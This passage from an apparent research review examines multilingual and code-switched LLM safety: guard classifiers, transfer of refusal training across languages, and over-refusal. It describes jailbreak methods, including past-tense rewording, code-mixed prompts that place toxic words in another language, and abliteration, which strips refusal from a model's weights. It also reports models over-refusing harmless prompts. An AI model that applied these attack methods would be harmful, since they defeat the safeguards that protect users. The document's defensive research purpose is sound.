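GuardReasoner, trained only on English, held up almost as well as MrGuard. Both write an explanation before giving a label, and Yang and colleagues credit this for their robustness. However, the guards differ in too many ways to isolate the cause, and the test can't show how many harmless mixed prompts each one would block.

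*X-Guard* (Upadhayay and Behzadan, 2025) translates everything into English before judging it. When it detects a mixed-language prompt, it translates the prompt piece by piece, which suits switches between sentences better than switches within them. On 100 prompts that changed language between sentences, half of them harmless, it labelled 83% correctly, against 62% for Llama Guard 3. Its accuracy also depends on the translator, and was 97.2% in English and 70.4% across 132 languages.

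### Held-out languages

*CREST* (Bansal and Mishra, 2025) provides the clearest test of held-out languages. Bansal and Mishra trained a classifier on safety data in 13 languages for use in 100. To choose the 13, they translated MultiJail into all 100 languages and ran the text through XLM-R, a model pretrained on all of them. They grouped languages with similar representations into eight clusters and picked one or two well-resourced languages from each. They count Swahili as well-resourced, although MultiJail's creators class it as low-resource.

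CREST was also tested on 11 lower-resource languages that were absent from its safety data, including Hausa, Javanese, Pashto and Sinhala. The larger version averaged an F1 of 86.3 in English over six test sets and 84.8 in the held-out languages. A separate experiment supports training on related languages. A classifier trained only on Hindi scored 86.1 in Sindhi, while one trained on Sindhi scored 85.6.

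Four of the six test sets contain only unsafe prompts, so the drop of 1.5 points is weak evidence of almost complete transfer. The results are worse on the two sets that also include harmless prompts. The table compares these two with RedTeam-2K, which has only unsafe prompts.

| Test set | Harmless prompts | English | Mean of 11 held-out languages | Thai |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RedTeam-2K | None | 82.8 | 84.2 | 88.4 |
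| Aegis 2.0 | Some | 85.2 | 81.3 | 79.8 |
| JBB-Behaviors | Half | 78.1 | 73.7 | 68.6 |

CREST caught more harmful prompts in Thai than in English, but it did worse in Thai when the test also included harmless prompts, probably because it flags more prompts of every kind in some unfamiliar languages. Its Thai score on JBB-Behaviors is only slightly above the 66.7 that a guard would get by flagging every prompt.

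CREST has a similar problem in English. On XSTest, a set of 250 harmless prompts that sound dangerous and 200 harmful ones, the larger version scored 69.8. Flagging everything would score about 62.

On CSRT, the smaller version of CREST had an F1 score of 93.2 and PolyGuard had 90.6, although CREST was trained on no mixed-language data and its safety data covered only five of the test's ten languages. Bansal and Mishra labelled every CSRT prompt unsafe, so these scores mean that CREST caught about 87% of the prompts and PolyGuard about 83%. With 315 prompts, that gap could be due to chance.

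XLM-R's pretraining had already covered all 11 held-out languages, as is usual. The non-English test prompts in the six sets are machine translations, like most of the training data. On a set of harmful questions about particular cultures, which Bansal and Mishra describe as naturally collected, the larger CREST scored 56.8, so it caught only about 40% of them.

### Synthetic and natural mixed text

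*BanglaShield* used the same program to make its training and test prompts, so its score of 88.3 doesn't show how well the classifier would handle mixed-language prompts written by Bangla speakers. The paper bases its warning about synthetic mixed text on *BERTologiCoMix* (Santy, Srinivasan and Choudhury, 2021).

Santy and colleagues continued pretraining mBERT, an early multilingual model, on 100,000 mixed-language sentences of one of three kinds. A program made the first kind by swapping words without regard to grammar, much as in *BanglaShield*, and the second by following a theory of where bilinguals can switch languages. The third kind came from real posts on Twitter and online forums. The researchers tested the models on 11 language tasks in Spanish–English and Hindi–English, none about safety, and concluded that real text worked best and synthetic text tended to make the model worse.

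The published scores support this only weakly. The simple average over the 11 tasks is 75.7 for the original model, 75.7 after training on word-swapped text, 75.0 after training on grammatical synthetic text and 75.8 after training on real text. The drop to 75.0 comes almost entirely from one task whose results varied widely between training runs.

*CS-YODAS* (2026) found a much larger gap in speech, in a test of a model that identifies which languages a speaker is using. Without natural code-switched speech in its training data, the model did well on synthetic mixed recordings but scored 0% on recordings of people reading mixed French–English and Hindi–English sentences. Adding natural speech raised those scores to 51.1% and 19.9%. Some of the original failure may have come from the sound of synthetic voices, which has no equivalent in text.

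PolyGuard makes a comparison closer to safety training, but between real and translated prompts rather than mixed ones. Kumar and colleagues trained versions of the classifier on translations alone, real conversations alone, and both. On a translated test set, the version trained on translations scored 85.0 and the version trained on real conversations scored 64.7. The version trained on real conversations did slightly better on a collection of outside tests, and the version trained on both came close to the better score in each case. For mixed prompts, this suggests adding whatever natural examples are available to the synthetic ones and keeping some natural examples for testing.

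### Recognizing harm and refusing

The guard results suggest that a model trained to recognize harmful content in some languages can also recognize it in others. This probably holds for chat models too, which also process every language with the same weights. But a guard only has to output a label, while a chat model has to refuse harmful requests and still give useful answers to harmless ones.

*BanglaShield* shows the gap between the two. The researchers sent the unsafe prompts as ordinary requests to the same six chat models, then calculated what would have happened if a filter had blocked some of them first. One filter blocked any prompt that the model itself had labeled Harmful or Severe. The table covers the mixed-language form of the prompts.

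| Filter | Harmful or Severe prompts answered (%) | Offensive prompts blocked (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 36.6 | – |
| The model's own labels | 30.5 | 23.6 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 27.8 | 25.8 |
| PolyGuard | 19.2 | 56.4 |
| IndicGuard | 16.6 | 62.1 |

Excluding prompts that the models themselves labelled harmful removed 6.1 of the 36.6 points, or about one in six of the harmful prompts they answered. Better recognition would not have prevented those answers. The models did not label the other five in six as harmful, so recognition was the larger problem.

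The second column shows why recognizing a prompt as unsafe isn't enough reason to refuse it. The researchers wanted the chat models to give useful, safe answers to Offensive prompts, which are insulting or prejudiced but don't ask for harmful help. PolyGuard and IndicGuard correctly classified many of these as unsafe under their own rules, and so blocked more than half of them. A chat model trained to refuse whatever a guard flags would refuse many of them too.

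The researchers didn't try their own classifier as a filter, so its effect on what users receive is unknown.

One advantage of guards over safety fine-tuning is that they don't change the chat model's weights. A guard can wrongly block a question, but it can't make the model worse at answering the questions it lets through, as supervised refusal training did to Llama in Qin and colleagues' experiment.

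## Refusal training in some languages, tested in others

Ordinary refusal training, on prompts in one language or on translations, already makes models safer in languages missing from the training data. Code-switched examples are only worth adding if they improve on this baseline. Researchers have measured it in four experiments, but they trained and tested only on single-language prompts, so the results don't show how the models would treat mixed prompts.

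When unsafe replies become rarer in an untrained language, there are several possible reasons:

- **Real transfer.** The model has learned to refuse a kind of request, and it recognises that request in any language it understands.
- **Shared words or script.** The untrained language looks like a trained one. *Fraude* is the same word in Spanish and Portuguese, for example.
- **A general rise in refusing.** The model has become more likely to refuse everything, including harmless requests.

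When refusal appears to carry over to an untrained language, testing languages with their own script and no relatives in the training data helps to rule out shared words as the cause, and testing harmless prompts in the untrained language helps to rule out a general rise in refusing.

### RefusEU and the stripped models

Krasnodębska, Kusa and Lipani (2026) ran the largest controlled comparison in *Multilingual Refusal Alignment for Safer Large Language Models*. They built RefusEU, a dataset of harmful prompts in 12 European languages, each paired with a refusal as the better response and a compliant answer as the worse one. Language models wrote the prompts separately in each language instead of translating them.

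The training set has 2,889 pairs per language, and the test set has 1,400 prompts per language, 100 for each of 14 categories of harm. The test prompts are new, but the training set covers the same 14 categories.

The researchers wanted to measure the effect of their own training data, but the chat models they planned to use already refused well. Meta's 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 gave unsafe replies to only 3.0% of the test prompts. If English training had lowered that figure further, the researchers could not have told how much of the model's behaviour in Slovak came from the new data and how much from Meta's earlier safety training.

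They therefore started from models whose refusals other developers had removed using a technique called abliteration. It takes the average difference between a model's internal activations on harmful and harmless instructions as the model's "refusal direction", then edits the weights to remove it. The abliterated 70B model gave unsafe replies to 67.9% of the test prompts, and the 8B model to 59.4%.

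Starting from an abliterated model leaves plenty of room to measure a gain, but it may also make transfer look easier than it is. Abliteration removes one direction and leaves some of what the model learned about harm. A few thousand English pairs might restore refusal that used to work in all 12 languages, whereas a model with no earlier safety training would have to learn it from scratch.

### English only against all twelve languages

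The researchers trained each model with DPO on four selections of the data: English only, six well-resourced languages, every language except English, and all 12. The table gives the attack success rate, in percent, averaged within each branch of the Indo-European family. All 12 languages belong to that family and use the Latin alphabet.

| Tested on | 70B, stripped | 70B, English only | 70B, all 12 | 8B, stripped | 8B, English only | 8B, all 12 |
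|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 81.1 | 0.1 | 0.0 | 74.7 | 0.9 | 1.2 |
| German | 49.8 | 1.4 | 0.1 | 26.2 | 1.7 | 0.7 |
| Romance (4 languages) | 68.0 | 1.4 | 0.2 | 64.4 | 2.0 | 1.1 |
| Slavic (4) | 76.1 | 9.7 | 0.8 | 64.5 | 2.5 | 5.0 |
| Baltic (2) | 53.9 | 7.9 | 0.7 | 47.9 | 4.8 | 7.9 |

Training the 70B model on English data alone removed most of its unsafe replies in every language. The model still gave unsafe replies to 19.8% of the Slovenian prompts and 13.5% of the Slovak ones, compared with 1.5% and 0.7% after training on all 12 languages. With 1,400 prompts per language, the sampling error on the Slovenian figure is only about two points either way.

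The English training pairs covered the same 14 categories of harm, and the model refused almost every English test prompt, so unfamiliar kinds of harm can't explain its failure in Slovenian. Krasnodębska and colleagues conclude that English-only training is not enough for safety across languages, even within the same categories. In the six Slavic and Baltic languages they class as lower-resource, the English-only model was also less safe than Meta's original chat model, at 9.1% against 4.4%.

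The model trained on all 12 languages had 12 times as much data as the English-only model, which might explain some of its advantage. The six-language model helps to separate the effect of the amount of data from the effect of the languages covered. It had six times as much data as the English-only model, but none in the lower-resource languages, where its attack success rate was 5.2%. Adding those languages doubled the data and lowered the rate to 0.8%. Extra data in other languages helped somewhat, but data in the language itself helped more.

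For the 8B model, by contrast, English-only training left 2.5% of replies unsafe across the 12 languages, while training on all 12 left 3.5%, the worst result of the four selections. Krasnodębska and colleagues write that training on all 12 gave the lowest rates for both models, but their figures contradict this for the 8B model. The evidence against English-only training therefore comes only from the 70B model, with one training run for each selection.

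### Safe replies in the wrong language

The researchers also trained 11 copies of the 8B model, each on a different non-English language. All were trained on the same number of pairs, so differences in quantity can't explain the results. Each model was tested in the 11 languages it wasn't trained on. The English-trained model gave unsafe replies to an average of 2.7% of prompts, and the French-trained model to 3.7%. The average was 16.0% for the Lithuanian-trained model, 22.0% for the Latvian-trained model, and between 6.2% and 12.1% for the other eight.

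The researchers report better transfer between related languages, such as Polish and Czech, but the pattern is weak. The Polish-trained model gave fewer unsafe replies in Spanish (4.7%) than in Slovak (8.5%), which is much closer to Polish. Latvian and Lithuanian are each other's nearest relatives, but English training protected each better than training on the other did. The English-trained model even gave fewer unsafe replies to Latvian prompts than the Latvian-trained model did (6.2% against 8.1%).

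One reason may be that the small model often stopped answering in the user's language. The table covers Slovak prompts only, and each row is one copy of the 8B model.

| Trained on | Replies in Slovak (%) | Unsafe replies (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None (stripped model) | 73.8 | 62.1 |
| French | 7.6 | 1.9 |
| German | 10.0 | 4.4 |
| English | 23.4 | 3.6 |
| Czech | 24.8 | 6.1 |
| Polish | 27.1 | 8.5 |
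| Spanish | 31.2 | 8.4 |
| Slovenian | 45.7 | 9.1 |
| Portuguese | 70.7 | 23.7 |
| Italian | 78.6 | 25.3 |
| Lithuanian | 5.1 | 12.3 |
| Latvian | 16.0 | 18.4 |

Apart from the two Baltic rows, the less often a model replied in Slovak, the safer it was. The model had probably learned to refuse in the language of its training data and gave Slovak users the same refusal. That refusal counts as a safe reply and does block the attacker, but a Slovak speaker may not be able to read it. The 70B model, for which English-only training left the larger gaps, replied in Slovak 99% of the time after that training.

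A general rise in refusing could also explain part of RefusEU's gains, because every prompt in the data is harmful and every better response is a refusal. A reviewer checked 100 pairs per language and found the worse response dangerous in 93 of the English pairs but only 57 of the German ones. The remaining German pairs train a model to prefer a refusal to a harmless reply.

Krasnodębska and colleagues tested harmless requests with a small set of 50 everyday tasks they wrote for each language, such as rephrasing a sentence. Another model scored the answers from 1 to 5. On the 8B model, English-only training lowered the average correctness score in lower-resource languages from 2.05 to 1.14, close to the minimum, as would be expected if the model refused or misunderstood harmless tasks. This evidence is shaky because the published tables for correctness and fluency contain some identical values,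 which suggests a copying error.

Neuwinger and colleagues later tested a publicly released RefusEU model, which they say was trained from the ordinary Llama 3.1 8B chat model. On MultiJail, it gave almost no unsafe replies in English or any of nine other languages. Eight of those nine, including Korean, Thai and Swahili, are not in RefusEU. The refusals may have transferred to languages far outside Europe, or the model may refuse nearly everything. The researchers did not report an over-refusal rate with this result, so it doesn't show which explanation is correct.

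### Adding translations to English data

Miao, Qiu and colleagues (2026) also compared English-only and multilingual data in *Who Bridges Safety?*. They looked for neurons that contribute strongly to refusals, traced the links between such neurons in neighbouring layers, and called the resulting chains "safety pathways". English and other languages share some of these pathways. The researchers then trained only the weights on the English pathways, which make up less than 1% of the model.

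The study used harmful requests in English paired with refusals, either alone or together with translations. It covers nine languages besides English: Chinese, Korean, Bengali, Thai, Swahili, Hungarian, Afrikaans, Italian and Nepali. The published comparison of the two datasets includes only percentages averaged across languages. AdvBench-x is a translated set of harmful instructions.

| Model and test | Before | English only | English and translations |
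|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B, AdvBench-x | 3.8 | 1.2 | 0.2 |
| Gemma 2 9B, MultiJail | 12.3 | 3.9 | 2.3 |
| Qwen 3 8B, AdvBench-x | 22.8 | 5.9 | 1.8 |
| Qwen 3 8B, MultiJail | 15.2 | 23.4 | 8.3 |

For Google's Gemma, English data alone produced about 84% of the improvement on MultiJail that the full data did. Translations added little in absolute terms because little remained to fix.

English data alone didn't make Qwen safer on MultiJail, so the model needed the translations. The paper may have swapped Qwen's "before" figures for MultiJail and AdvBench-x, since elsewhere it shows Qwen doing worse on MultiJail. If so, English-only training left the MultiJail rate almost unchanged, at 23.4% against 22.8%. If the figures are correct, English-only training made the model less safe.

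### Leaving Korean out

Miao and colleagues removed one language at a time from Gemma's training data, then tested the trained model on the missing language. The table gives attack success rates before and after training.

| Left out | Nearest language in the data | AdvBench-x (%) | MultiJail (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Korean | No relative, and its own alphabet | 4.8 → 0.6 | 10.2 → 1.9 |
| Hungarian | No relative, but Latin letters | 2.1 → 0.6 | 9.2 → 4.4 |
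| Afrikaans | English; same branch and alphabet | 2.7 → 0.2 | 4.4 → 2.9 |
| Nepali | Bengali; same branch, different script | 3.9 → 0.6 | 13.7 → 2.9 |
| Bengali | Nepali; same branch, different script | 4.8 → 1.4 | 13.0 → 7.3 |

Korean improved most on MultiJail. It shares neither an alphabet nor a language family with any language in the training data, so shared vocabulary can't explain much of that gain. A general rise in refusals is also an unlikely explanation for Gemma, whose refusal rate on the harmless English prompts in XSTest fell from 0.8% to 0.4% after the full training. Miao and colleagues did not run a matching test on harmless Korean prompts, though refusals on a multilingual exam stayed below 1%.

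Including Korean in the training data made almost no difference. Gemma gave unsafe replies to five of the 315 Korean MultiJail prompts in the main experiment, which included Korean training data, and to six when the researchers left Korean out. Including Bengali made a larger difference. Gemma gave 13 unsafe replies in Bengali when it was trained on the language and 23 when it was not.

The comparison is rough because two tables give different figures for the untrained model. It gave unsafe replies to 46 of the Korean prompts in one table and 32 in the other, although the model and prompts appear to be the same. That gap of 14 is much larger than the difference between five and six.

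Llama 3.1 8B started out much worse in Korean, with 52.4% unsafe replies on MultiJail, and reached 2.0% after training that included Korean. The researchers did not train Llama without Korean, so nobody knows how much of that larger improvement would remain if Korean were left out.

The refusals might have transferred without the targeted training method. On Gemma, ordinary LoRA training and training only the pathways both averaged 2.5% on MultiJail. On Qwen, the targeted method did far better, at 8.3% against 24.9% for LoRA. The held-out test didn't include LoRA, so it's unclear whether LoRA would have protected Korean equally well.

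### Sixteen languages without templates

The widest test uses the template data from Neuwinger and colleagues, who trained models on prompts in 44 languages and tested them in 60, so 16 of the test languages were absent from the safety data. The test requests came from HarmBench, a different source from the training requests. The researchers also trained on general instruction data and harmless prompts built from the same templates, and finished with DPO on the model's own replies.

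None of the templates they describe mixes languages, but some prompts may contain a foreign name by accident, since names such as EternalBlue (a leaked hacking tool) stay the same in any language.

The next table gives the attack success rate on translated prompts for each held-out language, before and after training. Apertus is an open Swiss model.

| Held out | Nearest language in the training data | Apertus 8B (%) | Llama 3.1 8B (%) |
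|---|---|---|---|
| Georgian | No relative, own script | 13.7 → 1.3 | 21.3 → 2.2 |
| Armenian | Only distant relatives, own script | 12.2 → 1.1 | 8.3 → 2.3 |
| Basque | No relative, Latin script | 13.7 → 1.7 | 29.2 → 1.5 |
| Irish | Only distant relatives, Latin script | 10.6 → 1.8 | 4.6 → 0.6 |
| Welsh | Only distant relatives, Latin script | 9.3 → 1.3 | 10.7 → 1.7 |
| Hausa | Only distant relatives, Latin script | 11.1 → 6.9 | 8.7 → 3.6 |
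| Maltese | Arabic, different script | 10.1 → 1.0 | 8.4 → 1.5 |
| Urdu | Hindi, different script | 7.6 → 1.3 | 22.8 → 1.5 |
| Zulu | Swahili, same script | 12.4 → 9.7 | 26.9 → 6.4 |
| Nepali | Hindi, same script | 6.3 → 1.9 | 30.9 → 3.5 |
| Belarusian | Russian and Ukrainian, same script | 13.5 → 1.9 | 9.4 → 1.9 |
| Bosnian | Croatian, same script | 10.1 → 0.9 | 20.1 → 1.7 |
| Catalan | Spanish, same script | 16.6 → 1.0 | 12.3 → 1.1 |
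| Galician | Portuguese, same script | 11.7 → 0.8 | 14.0 → 0.8 |
| Icelandic | Norwegian, same script | 8.0 → 1.8 | 11.9 → 1.6 |
| Luxembourgish | German, same script | 8.7 → 2.1 | 16.7 → 1.8 |

Georgian is unrelated to any of the 44 training languages and shares a script with none of them, but it improved about as much as Catalan and Bosnian, which are very close to trained languages. Zulu is fairly closely related to Swahili, a training language with the same alphabet, but both models remained much weaker in Zulu than in most other languages. Hausa also lagged. The models' pretraining data probably contains less text in Zulu and Hausa than in the European languages tested, so the models may understand them less well.

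Korean was one of the 44 training languages. Its rate fell from 16.6% to 1.1% for Apertus and from 30.7% to 2.1% for Llama. The results for Georgian were close to these, even though the training included no Georgian safety data.

Neuwinger and colleagues conclude that the training taught refusals that transfer across languages. The over-refusal figures support this more strongly for some models than for others. The table below gives each model's average rates over the 43 trained languages other than English and over the 16 held-out languages. The over-refusal averages come from the researchers' figures for individual languages. Olmo is an open model from the Allen Institute for AI.

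| Model | Attack success, trained (%) | Attack success, held out (%) | Over-refusal, trained (%) | Over-refusal, held out (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus 8B | 10.2 → 1.1 | 11.0 → 2.3 | 11.4 → 6.5 | 6.9 → 5.7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 16.0 → 2.0 | 16.0 → 2.1 | 4.6 → 4.8 | 4.0 → 6.8 |
| Olmo 3 7B | 24.3 → 2.8 | 15.1 → 3.3 | 2.6 → 22.1 | 2.3 → 14.1 |

After training, Apertus became much safer in the held-out languages while refusing fewer harmless prompts in them. This is the best evidence of real transfer in any of these experiments, because a general rise in refusals would have reduced unsafe replies but increased refusals of harmless prompts. Olmo showed both of those changes. After training, it refused one in seven harmless prompts in languages it had no safety data for, so part of its apparent transfer may be indiscriminate refusal.

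The over-refusal figures may include some reasonable refusals, because safety experts who were native or fluent speakers agreed with only 65% of the "benign" labels they checked. Some languages also had fewer than 30 replies that the judge could score, so the 0.0% rate for Zulu and Hausa on Apertus is weak evidence that the model answers harmless questions in those languages.

### Ordinary training on four languages

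Qin and colleagues trained models on English, Chinese, Arabic and Bengali prompts and also tested them in six other languages, including Korean. They tested supervised training, DPO and their own method, self-distillation, which needs no written responses. In self-distillation, a frozen copy of the model gets a harmful prompt, its English version and an instruction to reason in English. The model in training gets only the prompt and learns to match the frozen copy's word probabilities.

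The table gives the attack success rate on MultiJail for Llama 3 8B, in percent.

| Held out | Relation to the training languages | Before | Supervised | DPO | Self-distillation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Korean | No relative, own script | 17.5 | 4.8 | 1.9 | 1.3 |
| Thai | No relative, own script | 10.8 | 0.6 | 1.9 | 1.9 |
| Italian | English, same script | 22.5 | 3.5 | 2.9 | 1.3 |
| Vietnamese | No relative, Latin script | 13.7 | 2.9 | 4.8 | 1.6 |
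| Javanese | No relative, Latin script | 39.4 | 6.3 | 6.7 | 5.1 |
| Swahili | No relative, Latin script | 69.5 | 50.8 | 53.3 | 4.1 |

DPO cut the attack success rate in Korean by almost 90% without any Korean data. Swahili shares an alphabet with English, but supervised training and DPO left more than half of the Swahili attacks successful. As with Zulu, script was a poor predictor of where refusals would carry over.

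Self-distillation got Llama to refuse in Swahili without any Swahili training prompts, which suggests that the model already had this ability and that the training data for the other methods did not bring it out. The same method failed on Qwen 3 8B, where at least 63.8% of the Swahili replies still counted as successful attacks. Most of these were unusable rather than harmful. In the run with the lowest rate, 57.1% of all Swahili replies were invalid and 6.7% were unsafe.

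Besides damaging Llama's general ability, supervised training barely changed the rate in Arabic, one of the four training languages, from 11.4% to 11.1%. It helped Korean, which was not a training language, more than Arabic, so the supervised figures don't show a simple transfer of refusals from trained languages to untrained ones.

### Where mixed prompts could still add something

A further gain in Korean from mixed Korean–English prompts would be hard to detect in a model like Gemma, which gave only six unsafe replies out of 315 when Korean was left out of its refusal training. Halving that rate would prevent three unsafe replies, and detecting the change reliably would take about 2,400 prompts per model by the method used earlier for the curriculum experiment.

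Languages where ordinary transfer failed leave more room for improvement. Apertus still gave unsafe replies to 9.7% of Zulu prompts, and detecting a halving of that rate would take about 450 independent prompts. HarmBench contains many more Zulu prompts than that, but they all derive from 200 original requests.

The effect of code-switched training would be easiest to measure in Slovenian on the 70B Llama model. The attack success rate there after English-only training is 19.8%, high enough that about 200 prompts could reveal a halving, and RefusEU has 1,400. A developer could train one copy of the model on the 2,889 English pairs, a second on the same pairs with Slovenian words mixed into the prompts, and a third on full Slovenian translations of those pairs. Mixing would be justified only if the second copy had a lower attack success rate than the first, and it could replace translation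 only if the second copy did as well as the third.

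## Harmful requests that were not in the training data

Developers can list every language a model should support, but they can't list every harmful request people will type, so safety training also has to work on requests that weren't in the training data. These requests may involve a kind of harm that the data covers or a kind that it doesn't. For example, if a developer trains a model to refuse mixed Korean–English requests for help with bank fraud, a mixed request about a different bank scam is new but involves a familiar kind of harm. A mixed request for help forging a prescription involves a kind of harm that the mixed-language training data didn't cover.

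Most of the evidence concerns new requests of the same kinds as those in the training data. RefusEU's test prompts, for example, fall into the same 14 categories as its training prompts.

### Rewording requests in the past tense

The experiment with the most suitable design is in English and involves no language mixing. Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2024), in *Does Refusal Training in LLMs Generalize to the Past Tense?*, showed that chat models that refused "How to make a Molotov cocktail?" often answered when asked how people made one in the past. They had GPT-3.5 Turbo reword each of the 100 harmful requests in JBB-Behaviors, which cover ten categories, in the past tense up to 20 times. An attack counted as successful if any version drew an unsafe reply. The success rate rose from 1% to 88% for GPT-4o and from 0% to 74% for GPT-3.5 Turbo.

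The researchers then fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo on 394 past-tense versions of 50 of the requests, about eight per request, each paired with the same short refusal. They added varying numbers of ordinary conversations to the training data and tested the models on the other 50 requests, again with 20 attempts each. They measured over-refusal on 100 harmless requests about similar topics. The conversation counts below are calculated from the published proportions.

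| Refusals in the training mix | Ordinary conversations | Attack success, past tense (%) | Over-refusal (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | – | 74 | 3 |
| 2% | 19,300 | 24 | 6 |
| 5% | 7,500 | 0 | 22 |
| 10% | 3,500 | 2 | 32 |
| 30% | 900 | 0 | 61 |

The 2% mix is the best evidence that the refusals carried over to new requests. Attack success fell by 50 points, while over-refusal rose by only three. In the other mixes, the model also refused at least one in five harmless requests, so some of the fall in attack success to 0% may come from refusing more requests of all kinds.

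The test used only 50 requests, so a result of 0% is compatible with a true rate of up to about 7%, and the 24% could be off by 12 points either way. The 74% in the first row seems to cover all 100 requests, since it matches the rate in the main experiment, but the drop is too large for the difference in requests to matter.

GPT-3.5 Turbo is now several generations old, so these figures are out of date, but the design is still the right one for code-switched safety fine-tuning. A developer would write mixed-language versions of some requests, train on them, and test on mixed-language versions of the others.

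The nearest equivalents in mixed language are the Singlish experiment and *BanglaShield*. Both got good results on new requests of familiar kinds, but the Singlish experiment had no comparison model trained on unmixed text, and *BanglaShield* trained a classifier, not a chat model.

### Whether the repair covers other rewordings

Andriushchenko and Flammarion did not test their fine-tuned models on other rewordings, such as the future tense. Before fine-tuning, future-tense versions succeeded against GPT-3.5 Turbo for 25% of the requests. A model that had learned to ignore tense would refuse the future-tense versions too, but one that had only learned to refuse questions worded "How did people" might not.

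A later defence against the past-tense attack did better on this point. *ASGuard* (2025) finds the attention heads (components that pass information between words) involved in the failure and adjusts how strongly they act. The researchers report that the protection also held against two other kinds of attack. But they changed the model's internal activations directly, so their result doesn't show that adding training examples would protect as broadly.

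Small changes in a request's content can affect whether a model refuses it, as can changes in form. Neuwinger and colleagues built several prompts from each template by putting different harmful phrases in the same gap. In many cases, a model refused some of the prompts and complied with others. Testing only one phrase per template missed roughly half of the templates that could draw an unsafe answer. A model that refuses one code-switched version of a held-out request may therefore answer another, so a test needs several versions of each request.

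### How far tense resembles language

Andriushchenko and Flammarion contrast tense with language, citing earlier work in which refusals learned in English carried over to other languages. They suggest that a sentence and its translation have similar representations inside a model, while past and present tense need different ones, but they did not test this explanation. If it is right, mixed prompts should need less extra training than past-tense prompts, because English refusals would already carry over to many of them. The results for Zulu and Swahili show that English refusals do not always carry over.

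The two weaknesses may also have different causes. According to *ASGuard*, a model given a past-tense request still recognizes the harm, but a circuit that detects tense keeps the refusal from starting. Mixed language seems to interfere with recognizing the harm. In *Attributional Safety Failures in Large Language Models under Code-Mixed Perturbations*, Banerjee, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) measured how much each word of a prompt influenced the model's reply. The Bengali–English version of one question prejudiced against immigrants kept "immigrants", "destruction" and "waste" in English. These words had influence scores between 0.87 and 0.92 in the fully English version, and their scores fell by 0.4 to 0.6 in the mixed one. The model refused the English version but gave a prejudiced answer to the mixed one.

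This difference affects how much data a repair needs. GPT-3.5 Turbo already refused all 100 requests in the present tense, so it only had to learn from the 394 examples that tense makes no difference. A model that can't recognize a harmful request in mixed Swahili has more to learn. There are also many more ways to mix languages than to change tense, since a prompt can combine any pair of languages in any proportion, with either one supplying the grammar.

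### New requests in many languages

The models that Neuwinger and colleagues trained on multilingual templates allow a stricter test on new requests, though the training did not deliberately mix languages. The researchers tested them on the 200 HarmBench requests and on the 500 requests held back from WildGuardMix, the English safety dataset that supplied the training requests. The table shows attack success, in percent, before and after training with supervised examples and then DPO.

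| Model | New requests, same collection | New requests, different collection |
|---|---|---|
| Apertus 8B | 10.5 → 0.5 | 10.3 → 1.4 |
| Apertus 1.5 8B | 2.7 → 0.5 | 2.3 → 1.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 10.5 → 0.8 | 15.9 → 2.0 |
| Olmo 3 7B | 15.1 → 0.8 | 21.5 → 2.9 |

Training lowered attack success on both sets of requests, but the remaining rate was 2.5 to 3.6 times higher on HarmBench. Before training, the two Apertus models were about equally vulnerable to both sets. The HarmBench average includes 16 languages that were absent from training, but this explains little of the gap because the rates were nearly as high in the trained languages.

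The past-tense experiment split a single collection into training and test requests. Requests from one source probably resemble each other in style and subject, so its result somewhat overstates how well the training works on new requests.

### Mixed requests in ten languages

A model can fail to refuse requests about local harms because the words are unfamiliar, and the harm may be unfamiliar too. Banerjee and colleagues tested open models on prompts that mixed English with each of ten other languages, covering both general and culturally specific harms. Average attack success rose from 9% in English to 69% in mixed language, and exceeded 90% in some settings, including Arabic and Hindi. The effect was stronger for culturally specific prompts and for languages distant from English. It appeared in social media posts as well as synthetic prompts.

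This rise is far larger than the one on the CSRT prompts, where average attack success roughly doubled. Part of the reason may be that Banerjee and colleagues also had the models answer in mixed language, whereas models mostly answered the CSRT prompts in English. Many of the published examples also ask for a prejudiced opinion, not help with a crime. The 69% is therefore a poor estimate of how often models would give dangerous instructions to someone who mixes languages.

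To find out which words mattered, the researchers also ranked the words in each English question by toxicity score and translated only the highest-ranked ones. The table gives attack success for Mistral.

| Prompt | Bengali–English (%) | Spanish–English (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Fully mixed | 64 | 76 |
| Most toxic word translated | 28 | 51 |
| Two most toxic words translated | 18 | 39 |

Translating less toxic words instead, and leaving the most toxic ones in English, had more effect, averaging 64–65% across the ten languages, compared with 72% for fully mixed prompts. The researchers conclude that the context around a harmful word matters more than the word itself.

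If that is right, refusal might extend to held-out requests. Surrounding words such as "how do they" or "explain why" appear in all kinds of requests, while the harmful words change with the subject. A model that learned to read mixed framing in requests about fraud might recognize it in requests about weapons. Nobody has tested this by training a model.

The way the two languages are mixed also affects how to build the training data. Prompts that keep a harmful English phrase inside a Korean sentence would target the arrangement that was more dangerous here. Prompts that insert one Korean word into an English sentence would mostly train the model on cases it already handles better. Zhou and colleagues found that models differ in how much this matters, so a careful developer would include both arrangements.

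### Translation as an alternative to training

Banerjee and colleagues propose a fix that needs no refusal training and instead uses translation to restore the cues that the model loses in mixed-language text. It recovered roughly 80% of the lost safety. Applied to the average figures, that would lower attack success from 69% to about 21%, still more than double the 9% in English.

Translation has a clear advantage over fine-tuning on new requests. It puts the prompt back into the language in which the model refuses best, so it should help with any request the model would refuse in English, including requests missing from the mixed training data. Fine-tuning helps with those only if refusals generalize from the mixed examples. Like a guard model, translation also leaves the model's weights unchanged. However, it adds a step for every prompt that needs it and depends on the translator, a dependence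 that also limited X-Guard. Banerjee and colleagues tested finished models and did not compare their repair with fine-tuning on mixed prompts.

Translation into English helps less when the harm depends on local context. If an insult draws on a community's history, a model trained on English examples of harm may classify even an accurate translation as harmless.

### Why translated lists miss local harms

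Most multilingual safety data begins as a list of harmful requests in English. Neuwinger and colleagues point out that translation usually keeps the people, places and organizations in each request. A translated request about an American extremist group is still about that group. The list contains nothing about a movement notorious in one country but unknown elsewhere, or a slur that only one community uses.

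Aakanksha, Ahmadian and colleagues (2024) paid native speakers of eight languages to write harmful prompts for *The Multilingual Alignment Prism*. One speaker wrote a Filipino prompt asking why the Badjao should not receive an education. The Badjao are an Indigenous people in the Philippines whom the school system has left out. The English translation contains no violent or abusive word, and a reader who doesn't know the name could miss the prejudice.

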